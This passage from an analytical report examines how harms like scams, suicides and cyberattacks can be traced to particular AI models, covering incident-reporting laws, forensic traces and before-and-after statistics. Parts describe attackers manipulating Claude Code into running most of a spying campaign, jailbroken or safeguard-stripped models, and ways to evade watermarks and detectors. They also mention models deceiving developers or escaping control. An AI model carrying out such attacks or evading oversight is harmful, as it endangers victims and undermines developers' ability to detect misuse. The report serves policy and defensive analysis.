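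- the fraudster used a route on which the developer keeps logs,
- the developer has not yet deleted them,
- the fraudster did not translate or rewrite the text much, and
- the police know which developer to ask.

The last condition is a problem because the police would usually need to know already which developer's system was involved. They could send the messages to every large developer, but few forces would do that for one complaint, and developers have good reasons not to let outsiders search private conversations.

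According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission believes the signs leading up to a serious incident are often scattered, short-lived and already overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. The Commission therefore wants companies to document relevant information continuously, before anything goes wrong. That conflicts with the promise of no data retention that some customers pay for.

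Suicides are often easier than scams to trace to a specific AI product. The person who died is also the person who used the chatbot, so relatives may find the conversation, labeled with the product's name, on a phone or laptop. In a scam, the conversation is on the fraudster's device. Developers publish reports on criminals they have caught using their models, but most of those investigations start from a suspicious account rather than a victim.

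### Who has to report what

A legal duty to report could fill some of these gaps by giving the developer a reason to look for harm. The main rules differ greatly in how much harm must occur before a developer has to report it.

| | Who reports | Harm that triggers a report | Required link to the AI | First deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | One death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious cyber breach; certain violations of rights; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | The model's involvement led to the harm "directly or indirectly", or the developer suspects so with reasonable likelihood | 2 days (infrastructure), 5 (cyber), 10 (death) or 15 (other) | No duty to publish |
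| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Much the same, without a separate entry for cyber breaches | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 2, 10 or 15 days | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Mainly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The model "materially contribute[d]" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
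| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |

Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The deadlines in the table come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. A developer that signs the Code must also update its first report at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved and must include the inputs and outputs involved, as far as the developer knows them. These would be very useful for attribution, but the developer does not have them on most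 of the seven routes.

Article 73 covers AI systems in sensitive fields, whatever model they run on. The company that sells a system as its own has to report, so a deployer that builds a hiring tool on model X could have to report instead of X's developer. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but it has little practical effect for now because the Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) have postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

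California's threshold is far higher. The law also counts only harm from certain model behaviour, according to its text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The AI-labelled losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 totalled $893 million, which would not reach the law's billion-dollar mark even if one incident had caused them all.

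Some incidents have a lower threshold for reporting. A single injury is enough if it results from model weights being stolen or tampered with, or from a loss of control over the model. A model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk can trigger a report before anyone is hurt. Fraud or self-harm involving a chatbot would not usually include any of these circumstances.

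New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that it did, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer therefore cannot wait until it is sure. If a large developer fails to report, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

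Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 2028, the Illinois law will also require yearly independent audits of large developers, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could in principle check whether a developer that reported no incidents had looked for any.

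As of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed rules requiring AI-specific incident reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

### What the laws mean by a cause

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) comes closer than any of the other texts to the difference H₁ − H₀. Under the draft, an incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The cause may be indirect, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. The draft limits this to uses that the provider intended or could reasonably have foreseen, including misuse. The Commission had not published a final version as of summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

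The words "in its concrete form" matter a lot when users can switch between models. In the earlier example, fraud losses are $100 million with model X and would have been $97 million without it. Suppose fraudsters used X in scams worth $15 million. Without X, most of them would have used a rival model, sent slightly different messages and perhaps reached different victims. On a literal reading, none of the original scams would have happened in its concrete form without X, so X caused all $15 million, even though it raised total losses by only $3 million.

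This is a sensible rule for investigating an accident, since a company shouldn't escape scrutiny just because its competitor's product would have failed too. But adding up such reports would not measure a model's effect on national losses. The draft explicitly excludes general-purpose models under Article 55, so a chatbot's developer can use it only as a rough guide.

For those developers the Code uses the looser word "involvement", and the deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware of it, so a company that never learns its model was involved cannot miss a deadline. To limit this problem, signatories also promise to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. This will probably turn up cases that their logs would miss. But some official reports will then come from the same newspaper stories as entries in the public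 databases, so agreement between the two would be weak confirmation.

California's law doesn't define "materially contribute", but it implies a baseline by excluding the risk from information that anyone could get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore argue that the information was available in a textbook, but not that it was available from a rival's chatbot. In the fraud example, this means comparing the actual world with one that has no general-purpose AI, which gave an effect of $20 million, rather than with one that lacks only model X.

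Even if Claude had contributed to the Minab strike, Anthropic would probably have had nothing to report under California's law. The number of children killed was more than twice the law's threshold of 50, but the law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and a strike that a human approved would not obviously fit any of the three kinds of conduct it lists.

According to IRMI, New York's law does not stop a large developer from asserting that another person, company or factor may be responsible for the harm.

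### What happens to the reports

Hardly any of this information will reach the public in a form that identifies a model. The EU's two kinds of report go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. In California, people cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that state officials can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly without details that companies call trade secrets.

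From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly "anonymized and aggregated" summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A reader might learn that there were four incidents but not whether one developer was responsible for all of them. The reporting form must cover the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law does not require it to cover the model's version, how the user reached the model or the evidence that the model contributed to the incident.

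The sponsors of New York's AI safety law say in the State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that it "expands access to critical safety incident reports". That access seems to be mostly for other government bodies, since the reports are exempt from the state's public disclosure law.

Given the thresholds, the American totals will probably be close to zero in most years. Such low totals would not be very reassuring, because a developer could have contributed to thousands of smaller harms without having to report any of them to the state.

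### Three cases

Suppose a small firm uses model X's API to build and sell a writing assistant. A fraudster in Dublin uses the assistant to write messages for a fake investment scheme and takes €2 million from 40 people. The loss would be far below the threshold in California or New York, and the model did not act without human oversight, since the fraudster chose the victims and sent the messages.

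The European rules are less clear. Article 73 would not normally apply, since a general writing assistant is unlikely to be high-risk. Whether Article 55 applies depends partly on whether losing one's savings is "serious harm to property". The Commission's draft guidance seems to be written for physical objects, because its criteria include whether the damage leaves the property unusable and exceeds 5% of the purchase price. The criteria also include the effect on people's livelihoods, which would favour counting the victims' losses. But the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a model that writes a persuasive message on request has worked as designed.

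The developer will probably never have to decide whether to report the fraud, because it sees one business customer with ordinary traffic, and the victims know only about the fraudster. Most likely, the police will receive 40 complaints and nobody will file a report about the model.

In a hypothetical case, a student in Lyon dies by suicide after months of conversations with a developer's chatbot, and his parents find the conversations on his laptop. If they write to the developer or a newspaper covers the death, the developer becomes aware that its model may have been involved. Under the Code, it then has 10 days to report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model's involvement led to the death, even indirectly.

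It is hard to say whether the developer should suspect that. The conversations may show the chatbot discouraging him from seeking help, or they may show a young man who was already very ill and kept talking to a chatbot that always replied. A cautious developer would report either way, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Another might read the same conversations and decide that the likelihood was not reasonable. A difference between two developers' report counts could therefore reflect their lawyers' judgement as much as their models' behaviour.

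If the same student had lived in Sacramento, SB 53 would not have required a report, because one death in these circumstances is far below the threshold. If he had used a companion app built on the API, the developer might no longer have had the conversations. The app's maker might have had them, but Article 55 puts the duty to report on the developer of the model. Signatories to the Code promise only to make it easier for app makers and users to tell them about incidents.

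Someone downloads the weights of an open model, trains it to stop refusing requests and publishes this derivative under a new name. A criminal gang then uses it to break into a German hospital group and encrypt its patient records. Of the three cases, this one fits the European categories best. The Code lists cyberattacks among serious breaches, which must be reported within five days. If the hospital group can never restore the records, the draft guidance on Article 73 would treat the disruption as irreversible, and the Code sets a two-day deadline for reporting irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

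But the original developer has no logs, and the hospital's computers may hold no evidence of which model the gang used. The developer would learn of its model's role only if the police or the press discovered it first. Even then it could not describe the prompts, and it might argue that the person who removed the safeguards had made a different model. New York's governor anticipated this problem when she signed the RAISE Act. Her statement, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), provides that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of what the developer knows.

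In California, the attack would count only if it met the threshold for deaths or damage and the model had acted without meaningful human oversight. The original model would also have to be above the computing threshold, because the law encourages but does not require reports on smaller models. The gang knows exactly which model it used but is unlikely to file a report.

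## Finding out which model was used in an attack or a scam

Criminals sometimes leave traces of the model they used. The best evidence is usually in the developer's logs or on the criminals' devices. Often the police have only the messages or malicious software that reached the victim, and from these they can usually tell, at most, that AI was probably involved.

| Trace | What it can identify at best | With an open-weight derivative |
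|---|---|---|
| Account logs | An account, the exact model and the text | The original developer has no logs |
| Chat history on a seized device | A product and usually an account | The app may not name the model, but the weights may be on the device |
| API key in malicious software | A developer and an account | The software needs no key from the developer |
| Prompt in malicious software | AI use, and the model if the code names it | The name may be one that the criminals made up |
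| Watermark | The developer that added it | Whoever runs the weights can leave it out |
| Test of whether one model derives from another | A model family | Investigators need access to the copy |
| Style of a text or of code | Probable AI use | Further training can change the style |

### What each trace can establish

Account logs are the most exact trace where they exist, but the account holder may not be the attacker. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes attackers who used customers' stolen API keys (secret codes that give software access to a paid account). One hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. Until someone investigates, such attacks appear to come from the company whose key was stolen.

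To connect an account with an attack, a developer needs something that appears in both its records and the evidence from the attack. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly been used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Even a good match may link the account's users to an attack without showing that they used the model to carry it out. OpenAI found that another group of accounts overlapped with a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but it found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious files in that campaign.

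Chat histories on a seized phone or laptop usually show the product and the account, though the product name can be wrong. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude and secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Anyone who examined a customer's laptop would have attributed the other model's answers to Claude. For open-weight derivatives, a seized device may be the best evidence available, because a criminal who runs the model at home has the weights on a disk, and an investigator can compare them with published copies.

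Some malicious software queries a model while it runs, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use such programs in real operations. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a later example, an Android program called PROMPTSPY. Its code contained a complete prompt and the model name "gemini-2.5-flash-lite", which is about as exact as attribution gets. The API key also leads to an account, but the program's operators can replace the key remotely, so the key in one copy may not be the one they used against an earlier victim.

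A model name in a program's code identifies the model the program runs on, which may not be the one that helped write it. Anthropic banned a user who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so someone inspecting it would find those and probably no sign of Claude.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. In one common design for text, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model picks words from the favoured half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Anyone who knows the rule can count the favoured words, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text. If 130 out of 200 words are favoured, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is below 1 in 10,000. For 26 out of 40, the same proportion, it is about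 1 in 25. Scam messages are often short, and translating or rewording them weakens the pattern. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the watermarking step. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums for the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, found that there is already a market in services that remove watermarks from images.

If investigators get hold of a suspicious model, they can test whether it derives from a known one, though this won't show who used it. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so comparing the two models' weights can reveal a common origin. Without the weights, investigators can ask both models the same unusual questions and compare the answers. That is weaker evidence, because a model trained on another model's answers also comes to resemble it in some of its responses.

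Such tests would be useful because criminal products are often familiar models with new names. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier research on 212 services that sold jailbroken models (models tricked into ignoring their restrictions). All 212 ran on just eight underlying services. In another case no test was necessary, because people who claimed to have developed a much-publicised crime chatbot told forum members that it used GPT-J 6B, a model anyone could download.

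Style is the weakest trace of which model was used. Google found criminals planning a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Their script contained textbook-like explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently invented. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded with "high confidence" that AI had helped to find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe the model was Gemini. It may have checked its own logs, which is easier than identifying another company's model. The style is good evidence that AI wrote the script but much weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. For the second claim, Google relies on the argument that language models are good at spotting flaws of this kind.

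### What developers have caught

The best-known case is the September 2025 spying campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group and said Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

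That percentage describes how the attackers divided the work between people and Claude. The share of the damage that would not have happened without Claude could be much smaller, since a state-sponsored group could probably have hired more people or used another model. It could also be close to 100% if the group would never have found the staff to attack 30 organisations at once. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that such operations often fail.

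Anthropic could name the model because the group had used accounts with the company. The attackers had connected Claude Code to open-source security-testing tools (Guru, Moix and Klein, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026), so on the victims' networks the intrusion may have looked much like any other attack with those tools. If the group had run an open-weight model in the same way, perhaps nobody would have learned that AI was involved.

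Other cases involved several companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a China-linked group that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor OpenAI had caught the year before. It also found phishers who used ChatGPT to look into automating their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but could not confirm whether they had done so. Adding up the companies' cases would count some of these groups twice, and no company could tell from its own logs how much each model contributed.

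OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that comes close to showing what happens when a model is unavailable. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, though the posts OpenAI could find attracted almost no readers. The same user described colleagues experimenting with DeepSeek and Qwen models on local machines, which OpenAI could not confirm. Another model appears to have replaced ChatGPT, but it is unclear from the logs whether a model or a person wrote the plan.

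Developers can sometimes learn a great deal about users from their inputs, but information about harm is harder to get. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members had ChatGPT edit work reports on how they avoided detection. Romance scammers operating from Cambodia used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to report on each victim. Their inputs suggest that they were talking to hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Even accurate figures would not measure ChatGPT's contribution, because targeted advertisements seem to have brought in many of the victims.

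Very occasionally, users report the outcome themselves. Anthropic reports that a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed.

### A developer that looks harder finds more misuse

The number of cases that a developer finds is the number of criminals using its model multiplied by the chance of catching each one. Suppose 1,000 criminals use developer A's model and 3,000 use developer B's. If A catches 40% of the criminals using its model and B catches 5%, A will report 400 cases and B will report 150. A will look worse, although a third as many criminals use its model. A company that only publishes its model's weights has no accounts to ban and will report no cases.

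Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on how much AI had helped and how dangerous the activity was. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second. They conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activity is riskier, but a share within a sample cannot show that the number of attackers is growing. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

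The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from 0.50 to 1.28. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same and better detection explained the whole rise, the chance that a higher-risk account would be caught and included, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to grow about 2.5-fold. That is a lot for half a year, so at least part of the rise is probably real. But Anthropic has since updated its detection software to catch the highest-risk users, which could raise the higher-risk share again even if attackers do nothing new.

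Published case studies are an even less representative sample. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its "most notable and novel", not as typical misuse. Such cases can prove that something has happened, but not how often. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies, whose reports much of the research relies on, have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

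Developers could get a rough idea of how much they miss by comparing which groups they have caught. Suppose OpenAI found 50 groups whose chats showed that they also used Claude, and Anthropic had independently caught 10 of them. That would suggest Anthropic detects about 20% of such groups. The true rate would probably be lower, because groups careless enough for one company to catch are easier for the other to catch. The estimate also depends on the companies catching groups independently, but in practice they pass each other tips.

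Detection problems make it hard to tell even whether a model raises or lowers harm. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. If OpenAI misses many scammers, that ratio is too high. The ratio also doesn't measure how much money a warning saves compared with how much scammers steal using a well-written message.

### Estimating how much malicious e-mail is AI-written

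Someone who wants a total could run a detector over a large collection of malicious e-mails. The detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written messages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written messages that it correctly leaves alone. The correction has the same form as the one for the FBI's AI label, except that specificity replaces the rate of mistaken labels (f = 1 − specificity):

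true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the detector flags 14% of the messages, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The true share is then 0.12 / 0.88, or 13.6%, which is close to 14% because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. With a specificity of 90%, the detector would flag 10% of messages even if people had written all of them, and the estimate would fall to 5%.

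| 14% of messages flagged | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity 98% | 13.6% | 20.7% |
| Specificity 95% | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| Specificity 90% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Specificity 86% | 0% | 0% |

A headline such as "14% of malicious e-mail is AI-written" means little without the detector's error rates. An analyst can estimate specificity by running the detector on e-mails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since people wrote nearly all of those. That estimate may no longer hold for today's e-mails if people have since picked up phrases from chatbots. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, members also now routinely have AI "improve" their posts, which makes it unclear whether those posts should count as AI-written.

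Sensitivity is harder to estimate. The analyst can generate test messages with known models, but criminals may use other models or edit the output. OpenAI banned a scam network that had asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. Changes like this can lower sensitivity and hide a trend. Suppose the true share of AI-written messages rises from 10% to 14% while sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% and specificity stays at 98%. The flagged share would fall from 10.8% to 10.1%, and the analyst might report that criminals were using AI less.

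Even a perfect detector would leave the counterfactual baseline unknown.

### What people discuss on underground forums

Criminals' conversations are another source of evidence, and they do not depend on developers catching their users. Earlier research on criminals' use of AI mostly relied on theory, laboratory tests, interviews and published cases, apart from a statistical comparison before and after ChatGPT's release. Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for AI-related terms. They kept threads that began after ChatGPT's release, which left 97,895 threads up to December 2025 and 175,290 in a second sample that ran to July 2026.

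Software grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely. Of these, 300 came from a random sample, 300 from a sample spread across topics, and 2,603 from a language model's search for discussions of AI-assisted programming and hacking. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The correction can be applied to a published figure, the share of threads that the language model flagged. The model flagged 2.7% of the threads, and the researchers judged about 80% of those relevant. That implies a specificity of about 99.5%, but the researchers did not measure how many relevant threads the model missed. If its sensitivity was 90%, about 2.4% of all the threads were relevant, and if it was 50%, about 4.3% were. The researchers used the model only to find threads to read. They warn that its selection alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture,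 because it missed other uses of AI that were much more common.

Overall, the researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Beginners got little help from chatbots because they could not spot the chatbots' mistakes and already had ready-made scripts. This makes the counterfactual baseline unusually concrete, since an unskilled hacker without AI would have copied someone else's script. Skilled users saved some time, much as they had with reference sites. Until the end of 2025, the researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find new security flaws.

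AI mattered more in businesses that already relied on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. But some romance scammers complained that they were losing potential victims, who could get companionship from chatbots instead.

Safeguards also seem to have had some effect. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of services that make fake nude images, reasoning that better safeguards would raise them. In 2023, one seller charged a dollar per picture.

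In 2026, many forum members started using Claude for programming, mostly for the ordinary code that any business needs. In several threads, someone announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that it made no money. The researchers found no evidence of major disruption to hacking up to mid-2026, and they advise policymakers not to panic.

Anyone can join these forums, so the study leaves out states, organised groups and people who talk only in private. The group behind the September 2025 spying campaign would not have asked for advice there. Successful criminals may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that people would normally start selling tools and guides based on a useful technique, and they saw little sign of this. Their argument is good for methods worth selling, but less convincing for a gang that can earn more by keeping a method secret. The criminals in Google's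 report, who had a previously unknown flaw and an AI-written script to exploit it, may have been such a gang.

The topic counts are also incomplete. The software failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI. Some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord, where the researchers would have seen less of them.

Over roughly the same months, Anthropic came to the much more alarming conclusion that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The two findings could both be true, because Anthropic selected its most striking cases while the Cambridge team looked at what ordinary forum members were doing. A few individuals could be causing far more damage than before while most petty criminals carry on much as they did.

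These findings may not hold for stronger models. In nearly all of Anthropic's cases up to August 2026, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos. The forum data end in July 2026, so they cannot show what happens once criminals get regular access to models that capable.

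## Comparing harm before and after a model's release

Tracing particular crimes to a model doesn't establish H₀, the harm that would have occurred without the model. One way to estimate H₀ is to assume that harm would have continued its earlier trend. An analyst fits a line to the figures from before the release, extends it past the release date, and treats the gap between the line and the actual figures as the model's effect. Epidemiologists call this interrupted time series analysis.

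Luu and Samuel used the method to test whether cybercrime rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They found a large jump in each of two public databases. To their knowledge, theirs was the first study to support warnings about AI and cybercrime with statistical tests on real data. However, ChatGPT is only one of several things that could have caused the jumps.

### Projecting the earlier trend

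The standard equation is

Y = β0 + β1·time + β2·after + β3·time since release + error

Y is the count in a given week, and time is the number of weeks since the data begin. "After" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. Time since release stays at 0 until the release and then counts the weeks. The coefficients have these meanings:

- β0 is the level at the start of the data.
- β1 is the weekly change before the release.
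- β2 is the jump at the release.
- β3 is how much the weekly change itself differs after the release.

The counterfactual baseline is β0 + β1·time, so the estimated effect w weeks after the release is β2 + β3·w. The error term is the difference between the observed value in a given week and the value on the line.

*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places. After the ban began on 10 January 2005, hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, were 11% lower than the earlier trend predicted. It is fairly plausible that the ban caused this drop. The ban started everywhere on one day, and the acute effects of smoke on the heart fade quickly, so the researchers had reason to expect an immediate drop before they looked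 at the data.

For the gap to equal the effect of a model's release, four things must hold:

1. The earlier trend would have continued without the release.
2. Nothing else that affects the count changed at about the same time.
3. People recorded the harm in the same way throughout.
4. The effect arrived when the equation assumes it did.

The regression alone cannot test any of these. A narrow confidence interval means that the points lie close to the fitted lines, which can happen even if something other than the model's release caused the change.

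### What happened to the two databases

AbuseIPDB is a website where people who run servers report the IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) that attacks came from. The site offers only the last 30 days of data, so Luu and Samuel retrieved older lists from a web archive. They collected 464,190,074 reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. They also collected 281,115 scam reports that cryptocurrency users posted on Chainabuse from January 2021 to October 2023.

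| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly level at the start (β0) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly change before the release (β1) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at the release (β2) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| 95% confidence interval for the jump | 625,000 to 1,610,000 | 416 to 1,028 |
| Difference in weekly change afterwards (β3) | −16,670 | +10.2 |
| Projected level at the release | about 4.6 million | about 950 |
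| Jump as a share of that level | 24% | 76% |

The last two rows follow from the coefficients above them.

After the initial jump of 1.12 million reports a week on AbuseIPDB, the estimated gap shrank by 16,670 every week. By the end of the data, 48 weeks after the release, it was about 320,000 a week, less than a third of the original jump. It would have disappeared after 67 weeks if the trend lines had continued. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial because 16,670 is small next to 1.12 million, but this overlooks how the decline accumulates. Its confidence interval just includes zero, so the gap may have lasted longer. They suggest that people had become more aware of AI-driven scams, which would be an odd explanation for a fall in reports from server administrators, though they also mention better defensive software.

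The count can differ greatly from the number of crimes. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, AbuseIPDB asks users to report a persistent address roughly once a day, so one machine can produce many reports. Programs such as Fail2Ban, which blocks attackers, can also send reports to AbuseIPDB automatically. If several large hosting companies turned that feature on in the winter of 2022, the total would have risen without any additional attacks. The total could also have risen because the web archive saved more lists.

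Seasonality is another problem. The "before" period, January to November 2022, contains no December, so the regression cannot account for any normal rise in attacks or reports around Christmas. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that an uneven spread of months before and after can bias the result, especially in a short series.

### A reporting site that opened in the "before" period

Chainabuse has a more basic problem. Its data begin in January 2021, but the site opened on 18 May 2022 with "hundreds of reports", according to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022). The fitted line implies about 49,000 reports dated before the site opened, so nearly all of them must have been added after it opened.

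The reports from before May 2022 may have come from BitcoinAbuse, an older site. On 11 October 2023, one day after the study's data end, TRM Labs (2023) announced that it had bought BitcoinAbuse and combined the two sites' past reports. If that is the source, the series covers one site until May 2022 and two afterwards. A new website also needs time to become known, so the number of reports to it would have grown for a while even if the number of scams had stayed the same.

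That growth can look like a jump at ChatGPT's release. In an invented series, reports hold steady at 500 a week for 72 weeks, then a new site opens and the weekly total grows by 20 each week. Nothing happens in week 100. If an analyst enters week 100 as a model's release date, the regression will show a jump of about 300 reports a week, followed by faster growth than before. This is because it fits one straight line to the whole period before week 100, and that line is too flat for the last weeks of the period. Luu and Samuel also found a jump followed by faster growth, though their jump was bigger.

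By contrast, reports on BitcoinAbuse, an older site covering much the same kinds of crime, fell by about half in the months after ChatGPT's release. Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues (2024), in *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds*, collected most of the site's reports and estimated what share of each year's total they had. Their figures imply about 1,300 reports a week in 2022 and about 630 a week from January to early June 2023. Some users had probably moved to Chainabuse, which would explain part of its growth. In early June 2023, BitcoinAbuse began redirecting its visitors there, which would have raised Chainabuse's later counts.

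BitcoinAbuse published reports without checking them first. Gomez and colleagues found that three of the site's six categories, including ransomware, consisted mostly of spam and other entries that did not describe abuse. If Chainabuse's older reports include these entries, even the pre-release baseline counts some spam as reports of abuse.

The published Chainabuse figures are also inconsistent. A regression of this kind matches the average of its data, so the weekly values on the fitted lines should sum to roughly the number of reports. They do for AbuseIPDB, to within about 3%, but for Chainabuse they sum to about 163,000 instead of 281,115. Luu and Samuel may have removed duplicates before fitting the lines, but a gap of that size makes the 722 harder to rely on.

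### How quickly could criminals have reacted?

For ChatGPT to have caused these jumps, criminals would have had to start using it very quickly. According to *Back to the Hype*, a survey of criminal forums and services by the security company TrendAI, criminals adopt AI more slowly than legitimate businesses. ChatGPT had no API of its own until March 2023, so in the first months criminals would have had to copy text by hand or write software to operate the website. To attack from more IP addresses, they would also have needed more machines, which a chatbot does not supply. ChatGPT could help write a script that makes better use of machines an attacker already controls, but probably not on a scale of a million addresses a week within days.

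Phishing is a better place to look for an early effect, because ChatGPT wrote messages well from the start. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found little sign of one. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing complaints from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts phishing attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. The count then stayed fairly stable.

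Lukošiūtė and Swanda take the drop as a sign that writing e-mails was not what limited phishers. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Such scammers have little use for a chatbot's polished prose. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda leave open the possibility that criminals were adopting AI gradually, and a gradual effect would be hard to see in a year of data.

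The Freenom closure also shows how misleading a release date can be. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. An analyst who applied the equation to the Anti-Phishing Working Group's figures using that date would probably estimate that GPT-4 had sharply reduced phishing.

Criminals react within days when a release gives them new bait. Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, detected two large spikes in malicious web traffic containing the word "ChatGPT" on the days OpenAI released the ChatGPT API and GPT-4. In a separate analysis, Unit 42 saw a surge of new AI-themed web addresses, such as "msftchatgpt", after Microsoft announced on 7 February 2023 that it was building ChatGPT into its Bing search engine.

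These are among the few before-and-after comparisons for later releases, and they concern the use of a famous product name. Someone who enters her card number on a fake ChatGPT site loses money because of the release, even if the fraudster never used a model. A before-and-after study would correctly include her loss in the effect of the release, but better safeguards in the model could not have prevented it.

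### Other events, and what the checks rule out

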